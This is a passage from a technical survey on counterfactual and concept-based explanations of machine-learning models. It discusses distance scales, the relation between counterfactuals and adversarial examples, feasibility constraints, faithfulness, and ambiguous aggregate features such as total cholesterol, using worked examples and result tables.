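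Completeness measures how well the concepts predict the model's output, so a high score does not guarantee that editing them will change that output. A concept can predict the output because it occurs alongside the real cause. If all the dogs in the data are in snow, "snow" might predict the label "dog" very well whether or not the model uses it. Yeh and colleagues also point out that the learned concepts could be complete but make no sense to people, in which case the model may depend on something that is hard to explain.

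If a bottleneck model has too few concepts, one remedy is to add a direct connection from the input to the answer. Koh and colleagues note that this weakens the counterfactuals. If "bone spur" is set to zero but the direct connection still carries information about the spur's appearance, the prediction may hardly change, and a user could wrongly conclude that spurs don't matter.

### Concepts that overlap and names that do not fit

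Related concepts often have similar vectors. Kim and colleagues give the example of brown hair and black hair, where photographs of both differ from random photographs in containing hair. Adding the "brown hair" vector therefore adds some of what "black hair" represents. Kim and colleagues suggest training the classifier to distinguish one concept from the other, which gives a direction for the difference between them.

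A vector can also capture something that merely accompanies the concept. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", the top three were all pinstripes, probably because the example photographs showed suits and ties. Adding the "CEO" vector to the activations might therefore also add information about suits.

Units in bottleneck models can also fail to match their names, even though people supplied the labels. For the bird images, Koh and colleagues gave every member of a species the same attributes, so all crows are labelled as having black wings if most do. A network could therefore score well on "black wings" by recognising a crow from its beak. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) uses other explanation methods to find which parts of the input the predicted concepts depend on, and reports that the concepts did not correspond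 to anything meaningful in the input. Koh and colleagues also found a mismatch in a knee model trained with a very low $\lambda$. Replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones made its answers slightly worse, because the upper part of the model had learned to use different values.

Researchers name sparse autoencoder features after training, and usually check a name by testing whether its description predicts when the feature is active on new data. Joshi and colleagues warn that scores on this test can be high even for random structure. They add that training finds one sparse set of features that reconstructs the data well but doesn't show that it is the only such set, so another run could divide the same activations differently. A stricter test of a name is to change the named property in the input and see whether the feature's activation changes, then change other properties and see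 whether it stays the same.

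## How the features decide which counterfactuals are credible

A counterfactual search usually returns the nearest edit that changes the model's output. Segments, latent variables and concepts each allow different edits, and which edit is nearest depends on the features and how the search measures them.

### How the scale of a feature changes the nearest edit

Suppose a lender approves a loan when an applicant's debt divided by her income is at most 0.4. One applicant has an income of $40,000 and a debt of $20,000. Her ratio is 0.5, so the lender refuses. To get approved by changing only one figure, she would need to cut her debt to $16,000 or raise her income to $50,000.

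| Measure of distance | Debt from 20 to 16 | Income from 40 to 50 | Nearer edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of dollars | 4 | 10 | Debt |
| Divided by the feature's spread (5 for debt, 20 for income) | 0.8 | 0.5 | Income |
| Difference in natural logarithms | 0.223 | 0.223 | Tie |

The three measures give three different answers for the same applicant, rule and pair of edits. The second measure is the kind that Wachter and colleagues recommend. Logarithms measure proportional change, so cutting the debt by a fifth and raising the income by a quarter count as equal, since both multiply the ratio by 0.8. Mixed changes also tie, such as a debt of 18 and an income of 45, which give a ratio of 0.4 and logarithmic changes that add up to 0.223. A search that uses logarithms therefore has no single nearest answer, and a detail such as its starting point would determine which answer the applicant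 receives.

Dividing by the spread can make an explanation depend on whose data the lender uses. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, imagine one lender whose data make an extra year in a job equivalent to $5,000 of income, and a competitor whose data make it equivalent to $10,000. Even with the same rule, the two lenders could give the same applicant different explanations. Barocas and colleagues call such scales somewhat arbitrary from the applicant's point of view. The scales describe how people differ from one another, but she needs to know how hard a change would be for her.

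One suggestion is to measure how much money, effort or time a change would take. This would make the explanation more useful, but the amount differs between people. Paying off $4,000 may be easy for an applicant with savings and impossible for one without. To estimate it properly, the lender would have to collect much more information about the applicant's life, which she might not want.

Researchers disagree about whether the nearest edit is the most plausible. According to *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), many methods treat closeness as the key to plausibility, while others require the result to be representative of the domain. Most researchers defend their choice on intuitive grounds.

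### Why the same search explains loans and fools image classifiers

The same search gives useful answers for loans but imperceptible noise for photographs, and a better scale would not explain why. Browne and Swift (2020) present this as an apparent paradox in *Semantics and explanation*. Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples solve the same formal problem, finding the smallest change to an input that changes the output. Yet counterfactual explanations are supposed to explain a model, while adversarial examples show it failing in ways that nobody understands.

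Wachter and colleagues suggested two differences between adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations. Most work on adversarial examples uses distance measures that favor tiny changes spread over many pixels, and the resulting images could not occur in reality. Browne and Swift reject both distinctions. Other researchers have changed a network's answer by altering a single pixel, and this small, visible edit still explains nothing. Networks also still misclassify some adversarial images after someone prints them and photographs the print with a cheap camera, so it is hard to call those images impossible.

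Their own answer is that the difference lies in whether the features the search changes mean something to the person who receives the explanation, as income and grades do and the redness of one pixel does not. On this view, a counterfactual that names an applicant's race is still a good explanation because it shows people what the model depends on, even if they conclude that they should disregard the decision.

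For images, Browne and Swift imagine stating the counterfactual in terms of a network's internal units. For example, the explanation might be that the network labeled a picture "building" because a unit that responds to hubcaps had an activation of 0.32, and would have labeled it "car" if the activation had been 0.87. They acknowledge that few units have such a clear meaning. One unit that researchers examined responds to cats and foxes, but also to cars.

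*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) instead distinguishes the two by whether the model has to be wrong. An adversarial example is a nearby input that the model gets wrong, while a counterfactual is the closest input with a different output, whether or not that output is correct. Freiesleben imagines an image classifier that never makes a mistake. Given a picture of a 3, a search can still find the closest picture that the classifier reads as a 9, so counterfactuals exist even though adversarial examples do not.

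Counterfactuals have to be as close as possible to the original input because an edit that changes more than necessary can include changes that had no effect on the outcome. Suppose the nearest counterfactual for a woman only raises her income, and a slightly more distant one also changes her gender. If she receives the second, she will think her gender counted against her.

Freiesleben also replies to Browne and Swift, arguing that meaningful inputs cannot be what distinguishes counterfactuals from adversarial examples. Adversarial examples exist even for tables with meaningful columns. In one of the paper's examples, an applicant gets a loan by claiming on the form to have two more pets than she does. Conversely, some methods produce meaningful counterfactuals for images without using any concepts from inside the network.

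According to Freiesleben, searches over pixels mostly find mistakes because the space of possible images is enormous and the training images occupy a tiny part of it. Images of different classes are also far apart. A search for an image close to a given one but with another label will therefore probably find one unlike the training data, where the model is unreliable. Tabular data has fewer features and simpler relations between them, and searches over it usually change only a few values, so the result is more likely to be a case that the model handles well.

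The two accounts classify the pets example differently. Browne and Swift's test is whether a person can understand the edit. Anyone understands "two more pets", so by that test it explains the decision. Freiesleben's test is whether the model's new answer is right. Assuming that owning pets does not make anyone more likely to repay, the new answer is wrong and the edit is an adversarial example. It would be very useful to a developer looking for faults, but the lender should not offer it as advice.

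Freiesleben's test is harder to apply because it requires knowing the right answer. People can supply that for a handwritten digit, but Browne and Swift point out that a loan decision itself determines what happens, so there is no independent fact to compare it with. Freiesleben recognises this difficulty and suggests a causal version, in which an edit is adversarial if it changes something causally irrelevant to the outcome and the prediction changes anyway. This version requires at least part of a causal model, which is very difficult to obtain and may be the wrong kind of description for pixels.

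Freiesleben also doubts that a better distance measure would eliminate adversarial examples. An adversarial image looks almost identical to the original, so any sensible measure would count it as close. The underlying problem may be that the model has not learned the concepts people use. If so, a different set of features can keep such edits out of the explanation without making the model less sensitive to them.

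### When changing one feature changes another

An explanation with clear and relevant features can still mislead if it treats them as independent. Barocas and colleagues illustrate this with income and length of employment. To put numbers on their example, suppose a lender adds an applicant's income in thousands of dollars to ten times her years in her current job, and approves the loan if the total is at least 65. An applicant with an income of 40 and two years in her job scores 60. A search that changes one feature at a time finds two counterfactuals: $5,000 more income, or six more months in the job.

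| What she does | Income | Years in job | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 2 | 60 | Refused |
| Takes a better-paid job | 46 | 0 | 46 | Refused |
| Gets a raise after three months | 43 | 2.25 | 65.5 | Approved |
| Waits six months | 40 | 2.5 | 65 | Approved |

The new job raises her income above the $45,000 in the explanation but leaves her further from approval than before. The raise is less than $5,000 but is enough for approval, because she has also spent three more months in the job. The counterfactual "If your income had been $45,000" is true of the model, but neither the new job nor the raise changes income alone.

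Barocas and colleagues conclude that features do not correspond neatly to actions. A loan applicant told to increase her income can change jobs, ask for a raise or work more hours, and each affects the rest of her record differently. If getting the raise would take six months of gruelling work, she might as well wait six months and qualify without it. If she needs the loan now and can change jobs immediately, income might seem the better feature to name, but only if the lender ignores length of employment.

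Features that the explanation leaves out can be just as important. An applicant told to raise her income and lower her debt may not know that the lender also considers length of employment. She could change careers while following the advice, and the lender would refuse her again. A short explanation is easier to read, but it does not list the features that have to stay the same.

Aiming for the stated value can also go wrong if the model's output does not consistently rise or fall as a feature increases. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people who have spent two to four years in their job over those who have stayed five or more. Someone who takes longer than expected to meet the other conditions could reach five years and no longer be favoured. A counterfactual that gives only the target value does not show this property of the model.

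### Searching only among feasible changes

One response is to search among actions instead of feature values. If $x_a$ is the person's record after an action $a$ and all its consequences, and $c(a)$ is the cost of the action, the search becomes

$$\min_a\; c(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x_a)=y'$$

For the applicant above, taking the new job would set both income to 46 and years to 0, so the search would reject it. Freiesleben cites work by Karimi and colleagues that looks for the smallest intervention of this kind. Calculating $x_a$ is difficult because it requires knowing what each action causes.

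Simpler methods limit each feature separately. *Counterfactual Training* does this and acknowledges that it is a simplification, since features such as age and education tend to rise together. A search that can raise education while holding age fixed could recommend getting a degree without accounting for the years it takes to earn.

*FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) deals with this case and tries to learn other dependencies from data. It trains a variational autoencoder, a kind of generative model, to produce counterfactuals directly. The loss rewards counterfactuals that change few features by small amounts, produce the desired output and lie in dense regions of the data. The program copies features that must not change, such as race, from the original record. Two further kinds of constraint represent dependence between features.

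The first is a rule that a person writes. For data on age and education, it says

$$\text{age}'\ge\text{age},\qquad \text{education}'>\text{education}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{age}'>\text{age}$$

where the dashes mark the counterfactual values. The second kind comes from a causal graph, a diagram of which features influence which others. A standard procedure called the PC algorithm estimates the graph by testing which features remain related once others are held fixed. The loss then penalises features that vary together without a link in the graph, and linked features that do not vary together enough.

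Markou and colleagues compared FCx with earlier methods on four public data sets, and FCx gave the desired output every time. The table shows the percentage of counterfactuals that obeyed the written rule on three of the sets. Two of these, Adult and Folktables, contain census records. The third covers law students, and its rule links LSAT score with law school tier. Like FCx, Mahajan and colleagues' method trains on the rule. CEILS edits latent variables with the aim of respecting causal relations, FACE searches for paths through dense regions of the data, and REVISE searches a generator's latent space.

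| Method | Adult | Law students | Folktables |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCx | 82.9 | 94.6 | 84.3 |
| Mahajan and colleagues | 70.4 | 75.5 | 68.0 |
| CEILS | 55.4 | 85.5 | 61.5 |
| FACE | 30.8 | 70.7 | 4.4 |
| REVISE | 6.3 | 69.5 | 40.3 |

The low figures for REVISE and FACE show that plausibility does not guarantee feasibility. A generator trained on ordinary records learns which combinations of age and education occur, but each record describes a person at only one moment, so the data don't show that people cannot get younger. A 45-year-old without a degree cannot act on a counterfactual that describes a 30-year-old with one, however plausible it is.

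The figures are less informative about how much better FCx is, because the score checks the same rule that FCx trained on, and most of the other methods never received that rule. The fairest comparison is with Mahajan and colleagues' method, which did receive it, and FCx leads that method by 12 to 19 percentage points. Still, about one in six of FCx's counterfactuals for the Adult data breaks the rule, although a program could enforce it exactly by discarding any counterfactual that breaks it. The rule is also weak because it requires age to rise with education but doesn't specify by how much, so it would accept a degree earned in a single year.

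Adding the causal graph raised the score by two to three points on three data sets and by 13 on Folktables. Changing the PC algorithm's threshold for a link made little difference, with a standard deviation of less than four points on every data set. However, both checks measure how often the counterfactuals obey the written rule, not whether the graph is correct.

The penalty itself may also be flawed. Two features can vary together because they share a cause, without either influencing the other, yet the penalty would discourage changing one alone. As the formula stands, with a positive threshold, it also requires linked features to rise together. It would therefore discourage the relation in Barocas and colleagues' example, where a new job raises income and shortens length of employment. To rely on FCx, a user has to assume that the written rules cover the important dependencies, that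 the list of fixed features is right, and that the graph is good enough.

### When sensible edits hide a senseless model

Constraints like these make the advice better, but they also stop the search from finding edits that would expose flaws in the model. Suppose the lender that looks at debt and income also approves anyone who lists at least three pets. The applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 20 lists one pet. A search restricted to income and debt finds that she would be approved if she reduced her debt to 16. This counterfactual is valid, plausible and accurately described, but it doesn't show that listing two more pets would have had the same effect.

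Barocas and colleagues raise a more serious version of this concern, which also applied to the law-school experiment. A search that favours easily changed features may hide a model's dependence on race, and people may then believe that the outcome was under their control when it was not.

*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) shows that a realistic edit made with a generator may reveal little about the model. The researchers trained a simple network to read handwritten digits, which it did with over 90 per cent accuracy, and used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. A plain search for the nearest counterfactual returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9. The second method, which looks for an image that the network classifies with high confidence, produced something like an adversarial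 example. The third, REVISE, which uses a generator, produced a convincing 7. The network assigned a very high probability to "7" in all three cases, so every image was a valid counterfactual, but much of the convincing 7's appearance came from the generator.

Altmeyer and colleagues therefore distinguish two properties. A plausible counterfactual resembles real examples of the target class, and a faithful one resembles what the model has learned about that class:

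$$\text{plausible: } x'\sim p(x\mid y')\qquad\qquad\text{faithful: } x'\sim p_\theta(x\mid y')$$

Here $p$ is the true distribution of inputs in the class, and $p_\theta$ is a distribution derived from the model's parameters $\theta$. To draw examples from the second, they start from a random input and repeatedly adjust it to raise the model's raw score for the class, adding a little noise each time:

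$$x_{j+1}=x_j+\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\nabla_x s_{y'}(x_j)+\epsilon\,r_j$$

The term $s_{y'}$ is the raw score, $r_j$ is random noise and $\epsilon$ controls the step size. A counterfactual's average distance from such examples measures how unfaithful it is, and its average distance from real examples measures how implausible it is.

The paper's own method, ECCCo, uses no generator. It adds two terms to the ordinary search, one that favours a high raw score for the target class and one that penalises uncertain predictions. The table gives results for California house-price data, where lower figures are better in both columns. The second group of networks learned to generate data as well as classify it.

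| Networks | Method | Distance from real examples | Distance from the model's own examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nearest input | 1.13 | 4.04 |
| | REVISE | 0.58 | 3.96 |
| | ECCCo | 1.94 | 3.69 |
| Also trained to generate data | Nearest input | 0.99 | 1.71 |
| | REVISE | 0.59 | 1.39 |
| | ECCCo | 0.69 | 1.40 |

REVISE's counterfactuals are about equally realistic for both groups, at 0.58 and 0.59, even though the networks have learned very different things. Their realism alone therefore can't distinguish the better networks from the worse ones. ECCCo's counterfactuals reflect the difference, since their realism score falls from 1.94 for the worse networks to 0.69 for the better ones. The second group also shows that a counterfactual can be both realistic and faithful when the model has learned realistic patterns.

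The measure of faithfulness depends on a choice of distance, so it too has the problem of scale. It also favours ECCCo, which searches for high raw scores, the same quantity that produces the model's own examples. The model's predictions do not determine those scores. Adding the same amount to every class's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, but if that amount varies from input to input, the model's own examples will differ. Two models that always give the same answers could therefore receive different faithfulness scores. On the handwritten digits, the faithfulness scores for the simple network ranged only from 0.243 to 0.248. The comparison between REVISE's two results is stronger evidence for the objection, because it does not depend on this measure being exactly right.

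*Counterfactual Training*, by some of the same researchers, changes the model instead of the explanation. The method generates counterfactuals for the current model throughout training. It penalises the model when the finished counterfactuals differ from real examples of the target class, and reuses the unfinished ones as adversarial examples for the model to resist. It can also protect a feature such as age by making the model less sensitive to it. Implausibility fell by up to 90 per cent, and the changes needed to reach a valid counterfactual without altering protected features shrank by 19 per cent on average. This addresses the cause of the problem, since sensible counterfactuals then reflect a more sensible model. However, only whoever trains the model can use the method, so it does not help someone who has to explain a model that has already been trained.

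### Separate features for advice and diagnosis

Another reply accepts the objection but limits its scope. Advising a person and diagnosing a model are different purposes, so they need different representations. The applicant needs features she can change, along with their dependencies, while a developer needs features that include the pets. On this view, a counterfactual about debt can omit the pets, and it is defective only if someone presents it as an account of everything the model depends on.

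Amgoud and Cooper give this reply some indirect support. They identify five types of counterfactual explanation, some about a single case and some about how the model treats a whole class, and prove that no explainer can have every desirable property. One of their results concerns an explainer that always returns a non-empty explanation, and returns the same one for every input that receives the same decision. Its explanations describe the model, because they don't vary with the individual. They prove that such an explainer cannot also guarantee that its explanations contain only values the input doesn't already have, which someone needs in order to know what to change. The theorem concerns types of explanation, not the choice of features, but it shows that one explanation cannot always both describe the model and tell a person what to change.

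Diagnosing a network takes more than removing restrictions on the features. A developer who searches over raw pixels will find adversarial noise for almost any ordinary network. She learns that the network is fragile, but not what it relies on in everyday cases. To learn that, she needs features that people can name, including ones that ought to make no difference to the output.

Adding those features to the list is not enough either. Suppose the spread for pets is 2, so listing two more pets is a change of 1.0. Raising the income to 50 is still nearer, at 0.5, so a search over all three features would return income. To find the fault, the developer has to hold income and debt fixed and check whether any change in the number of pets alters the decision. Wachter and colleagues' warning about counterfactuals that leave race unchanged therefore applies to any feature, even when the list is complete.

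The two purposes are also less separate than the reply suggests, because the advice has to work on the applicant's record when she reapplies. Suppose the lender's model also refuses anyone who lists no pets. If she reduces her debt to 16 as advised but her only pet dies before she reapplies, the lender will refuse her again. The advice was accurate for the record the search tested, which listed a pet. To know whether the advice will hold, the lender first has to find out which other changes could reverse the decision, including changes to features that nobody would think to mention.

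## What combined features hide about the model

The lender that looks only at the ratio of debt to income could tell the rejected applicant that it would have approved her at a ratio of 0.4, without saying how she might reach it. She would lose little, because the model approves every applicant with that ratio.

The ratio is a combined feature, one that summarises several variables. Totals, categories and composite scores do the same. All of them are many-to-one encodings: many model inputs share one value of the feature, much as many incomes share one bin. The ratio is harmless here because the lender's model ignores everything the ratio leaves out. Many models do use some of what a combined feature leaves out, and then two inputs can have the same feature value and different outputs:

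$$g(x_1)=g(x_2)\quad\text{but}\quad f(x_1)\neq f(x_2)$$

A counterfactual that gives only the feature's new value may then be true of one of these inputs and false of the other.

### One total, several answers

The standard example is cholesterol. High LDL cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease, and high HDL cholesterol lowers it. Suppose total cholesterol is the sum of the two, and a model flags a patient when LDL minus HDL exceeds 70. (This rule is made up for the example.) One patient has an LDL of 130 and an HDL of 50, so the difference is 80 and the model flags her.

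| Change | LDL | HDL | Total | LDL minus HDL | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 50 | 180 | 80 | Yes |
| LDL falls by 20 | 110 | 50 | 160 | 60 | No |
| HDL falls by 20 | 130 | 30 | 160 | 100 | Yes |
| Both fall by 10 | 120 | 40 | 160 | 80 | Yes |
| HDL rises by 20 | 130 | 70 | 200 | 60 | No |

Someone might tell her that the model would not have flagged her if her total had been 20 lower. The table shows three ways to lower the total, but only one of them, lowering LDL, removes the flag. The statement also suggests that a lower total is what matters, but raising HDL removes the flag even though it increases the total.

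A search program would still return a definite answer, because its decoder has to turn the new total into LDL and HDL values before the model can run. If the decoder lowers only LDL, the flag disappears at a total of 170. If it scales both down proportionally, the flag disappears at 157.5. If it lowers both by the same amount, the difference between them stays at 80 until HDL reaches zero, so the program finds no realistic counterfactual. The first two answers are both valid, but a patient who sees only the total cannot tell which decoder produced it.

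### The condition for a definite effect

Let $R(z')$ be the set of inputs that share the new feature value $z'$ and that the change could lead to. Moving the feature to $z'$ has a definite effect on the model only if

$$f(x')=f(x'')\quad\text{for all } x',x''\in R(z')$$

In other words, every way of making the change must have the same effect. For a total of 160, $R$ contains every pair of LDL and HDL values that add up to 160. If the only available treatment lowers LDL and does not change HDL, $R$ contains a single pair, and the explanation "total 20 lower" is exact.

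The condition comes from research on causes, where the outcome is a person's health rather than a model's output. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) uses cholesterol to show what goes wrong without it. In its hypothetical population, LDL and HDL can each be high or low, and total cholesterol is "medium" when exactly one of them is high. The probability of heart disease is then 0.1 if HDL is high and 0.8 if LDL is high. The paper's figures imply a rate of about 0.48 for the whole population, so moving everyone to a medium total could either help or do great harm. Among people who already have a medium total, high LDL is the more common reason for it, and the rate works out at 0.61, an average that matches neither group's risk.

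Spirtes and Scheines point out that if a randomised trial lowers total cholesterol in one particular way, it produces one clear result, with no sign that another way would have produced a different one. A decoder causes the same problem in a counterfactual search, because it changes the total in only one way and the output then appears to depend on the total alone.

Spirtes and Scheines then alter the probabilities so that heart disease depends only on the total. Both ways of reaching a medium total now give 0.3, so changing the total to medium has a definite effect on heart disease. But HDL also causes a second disease in the same example, with probability 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low, and the effect of the change on that disease is still ambiguous. Whether a combined feature is unambiguous therefore depends on the outcome. Total cholesterol would be a good feature for explaining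 a model that flagged patients with a total above 170. Retraining a model can also make an unambiguous combined feature ambiguous, even if the explanation software stays the same.

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, turned the condition into a requirement on pairs of causal models, one detailed and one coarse. Let $\tau$ be the function that summarises the detailed variables, and let $\omega$ match each detailed intervention $i$ with a coarse one. The two models are consistent if

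$$\tau\big(P_X^{\,do(i)}\big)=P_Y^{\,do(\omega(i))}$$

for every intervention on a stated list. The left side is the result of intervening in the detailed model and then summarising. The right side is the result of intervening directly in the coarse model. If $\omega$ matches two diets with the same coarse intervention, both must lead to the same summary. Rubenstein and colleagues describe how this failed in practice: some experiments that assigned patients to diets found that higher total cholesterol lowered the risk of heart disease, and others found the opposite. They conclude that anyone reasoning about the causes of heart disease has to consider LDL and HDL separately.

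For a classifier, the corresponding requirement is that the combined feature alone determines the model's output, that is, $f(x)=\bar f(g(x))$ for some function $\bar f$. The lender's ratio meets this requirement, but total cholesterol does not.

In *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, Xia and Bareinboim (2025) call their version of the requirement the abstract invariance condition, which allows two detailed values to share a coarse value only if they have the same downstream effects. They note that people who simplify a causal model usually assume this condition holds and can rarely check it, because the true detailed model is seldom available. Reducing the number of variables always discards information, and the condition fails whenever something later in the causal chain depends on what was lost. Someone explaining a classifier can test the condition more easily,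 by running the classifier on as many inputs with the same total as she likes and seeing whether the output changes.

### Saying how the change comes about

Suppose the patient follows a diet that lowers her total cholesterol by 20, mostly through HDL, and the model flags her again. Her doctor might say that she lowered it the wrong way. But if he counts a change as "lowering the total" only when it removes the flag, no result can prove him wrong.

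Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, show that causal models in general face this difficulty. They separate actions in the world from interventions in a model, and look for a rule that says which actions count as which interventions. Four requirements on such a rule seem reasonable:

- An action counts as an intervention if it produces exactly the result that the model predicts for that intervention.
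- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
- An action that creates new dependencies between the variables does not count as an intervention.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that any rule for what counts as an intervention is circular if it meets all four requirements. An action then counts as an intervention exactly when its result matches the model's prediction, so no experiment can refute a causal model that fits the existing data. Avoiding this circularity means giving up one of the requirements. For example, a rule can count an action as an intervention only if the action sets the chosen variables independently of their usual causes. Experiments can then refute a model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease.

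With a classifier, a counterfactual avoids circularity if it specifies the new input. Anyone can run the model on an LDL of 110 and an HDL of 50 and see whether the flag disappears. "A total of 160" does not specify an input, so it can't be tested until we know how LDL and HDL changed.

It is hard to say what changing some combined features would involve. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, ask which policies that influence gross national product should count as interventions on it. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, address this difficulty by requiring whoever builds a coarse model to specify how each coarse intervention changes the detailed variables. If the interventions on total cholesterol are limited to a few diets with similar effects on LDL and HDL, replacing the two with their total causes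 less error than if any diet is possible.

How much the result depends on the way of making the change is easiest to see when everything is linear, the case that Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Lost in Aggregation*. Let the combined feature be $A=\sum_j\alpha_jA_j$, and let one extra unit of component $A_j$ change the outcome by $\beta_j$. Suppose that raising $A$ by one unit raises each component by $d_j$ on average. Then

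$$\text{effect of one unit of }A=\sum_j\beta_jd_j,\qquad\text{where}\quad\sum_j\alpha_jd_j=1$$

For total cholesterol, both $\alpha$s are 1. The invented model uses LDL minus HDL, so $\beta$ is 1 for LDL and −1 for HDL. The effect per unit is 1 if the whole change is in LDL, −1 if it is in HDL, and 0 if it is split equally. The table shows these three ways of lowering the total. The components can also move in opposite directions. If LDL falls by 40 while HDL rises by 20, the total is again 20 lower, but the difference drops from 80 to 20, an effect of 3 per unit. The formula sets no upper limit on the effect.

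The result is the same for every choice of $d_j$ only when

$$\beta_j=\tau\alpha_j\quad\text{for every component } j$$

for some constant $\tau$, which Tsao and colleagues call proportional aggregation. For a linear scoring model, this means that the weights in the combined feature have to be proportional to the weights in the model. Tsao and colleagues consider this a strong assumption for most real aggregates. If the feature is the total time a person spends at school and the outcome is her later wages, an extra year of kindergarten would have to raise her wages as much as an extra year of high school.

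Tsao and colleagues mainly study a method that estimates causal effects from something that happens to shift the combined variable, as a person's quarter of birth shifts her schooling. The estimate depends on which components that influence shifts. Suppose one component lowers the outcome by 1 per unit and the other raises it by 2. An influence that moves both equally gives an estimate of 0.5 per unit of the total. A policy that raises the harmful component by two units and lowers the helpful one by one also adds one unit to the total, but changes the outcome by −4. The estimate was correct for the changes that produced it, but has the wrong sign for this policy. Tsao and colleagues conclude that every causal claim about an aggregate rests on an assumption about how the aggregate is changed, whether or not anyone states it.

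### Splitting the feature, specifying the change or giving a range

The simplest remedy is to split the combined feature and search over its components. For the patient, this gives two exact statements, "LDL 10 lower" or "HDL 10 higher", either of which brings the difference down to 70. Splitting also makes the list of features longer, and with thousands of components this removes the reason for combining them. The components may also be combinations themselves, and splitting cannot reveal a cause that is missing from the model's inputs.

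An analyst can stop splitting a combined feature once the model no longer distinguishes between its components. In an example from Xia and Bareinboim, three insurance plans lead to a claim being approved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. An analyst groups the first two as "cheap" and leaves the third as "expensive". "Cheap" is then ambiguous about approval, because it covers both 0.9 and 0.1. Grouping the first and third plans would lose no information about approval, but it would join a cheap plan to an expensive one. A customer who cares about price would find that category odd, so the groups that suit a model may not be ones that people have words for.

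Another remedy is to keep the combined feature and state how its components change, such as "total 10 lower, all of it LDL". This is equivalent to splitting the feature when there are two components, but it can be much shorter when there are many. For example, "spend 10 per cent less on everything" describes a change to hundreds of purchases. The statement holds only if the components change in that way, so a person who cuts only her largest purchase may get a different result.

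When nobody knows how the change will come about, one can use a distribution over the possible ways and report an average or a probability. Spirtes and Scheines mention this option, and Xia and Bareinboim build their method on it. The answer depends on where the distribution comes from. In the insurance example, one company mostly sells the good cheap plan and the other mostly sells the bad one. If customers receive the mix that each company usually sells, a cheap plan leads to approval with probability 0.74 at the first company, 0.26 at the second, and 0.50 across both. All three figures are correct averages, but any particular plan has an approval probability of either 0.9 or 0.1.

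The remaining remedy is to report the range of outputs over all the inputs that share the new value:

$$\Big[\min_{x'\in R(z')}f(x'),\;\max_{x'\in R(z')}f(x')\Big]$$

Spirtes and Scheines call the full range the most informative answer available when nothing more is known. Suppose HDL can lie anywhere between 30 and 80. At a total of 160, LDL minus HDL then ranges from 0 to 100, so a total of 160 may or may not remove the flag. At a total of 130, the difference is at most 70, so "a total of 130 or less would have removed the flag" is true however the total falls. But this requires a drop of 50 in the total, when a drop of 10 in LDL would have been enough. A counterfactual that is true for every way of making the change can therefore be far from the nearest one.

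Ranges also depend on which inputs count as possible. If HDL could fall to 10, a total of 130 would no longer be low enough. For a complicated model, a program has to estimate the range by trying many inputs, and if it misses an unusual one, the range comes out too narrow. Allowing for ambiguity can also leave few definite answers. In the cholesterol example, Spirtes and Scheines consider twelve questions about whether one of four measured variables affects another. Standard methods that assume every manipulation is unambiguous can answer six of them, but only two have a definite answer once ambiguity is possible.

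The remedies work best together, starting with running the model on a sample of inputs that share the same combined value, which takes little compute. If the output hardly varies, the combined feature can stay. If the outputs fall on both sides of the decision boundary, the feature needs to be split, or the explanation needs to include how the change comes about.

### Grouping thousands of films and words

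People who explain models of behaviour have a strong reason to combine features, because these models may have tens of thousands of inputs, nearly all of them zero for any one person. One input might record whether a person has liked a particular Facebook page. In *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021) measured what happens when the explanation instead uses categories of pages, films or words, which they call metafeatures.

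They used seven behavioural datasets and two text datasets, each with 943 to 137,806 people, pictures or documents and 1,682 to 190,991 features. They trained a logistic regression, a model that adds up a weight for every feature, on each dataset. They formed the categories with non-negative matrix factorisation, which finds groups of features that tend to occur together. Each feature went into exactly one category, and they recorded the share of a person's likes, films or purchases that fell in each category. They then trained a small decision tree to copy the model's answers, with at most five questions on any path and so at most 32 rules.

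The trees are general rules about the whole model, not counterfactuals for individuals. Fidelity is the share of unseen cases in which the rules and the model give the same answer. Stability is the average overlap between the features that the rules use when the program repeats the procedure on ten resampled versions of the data. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the rules give the true answer. Each cell gives the result for single features and then for categories, in per cent:

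| Data and prediction | Fidelity | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens films, small set: gender | 72.4 → 75.3 | 5.9 → 5.5 | 68.9 → 72.0 |
| MovieLens films, large set: gender | 75.5 → 78.9 | 8.5 → 75.2 | 73.3 → 74.2 |
| Yahoo films: gender | 77.3 → 80.4 | 22.6 → 18.9 | 72.9 → 74.1 |
| Facebook likes: gender | 75.1 → 81.7 | 11.7 → 18.8 | 74.8 → 79.7 |
| Supermarket purchases: age | 68.7 → 69.4 | 20.4 → 76.6 | 57.4 → 58.7 |
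| Dating-site ratings: gender | 77.2 → 94.5 | 24.3 → 65.4 | 94.4 → 87.9 |
| Flickr pictures: popularity | 63.2 → 83.7 | 38.4 → 38.7 | 63.2 → 79.7 |
| Tweets about airlines: sentiment | 90.5 → 90.8 | 33.1 → 17.7 | 87.4 → 88.0 |
| News posts: topic | 96.4 → 96.1 | 26.5 → 15.8 | 96.1 → 95.8 |

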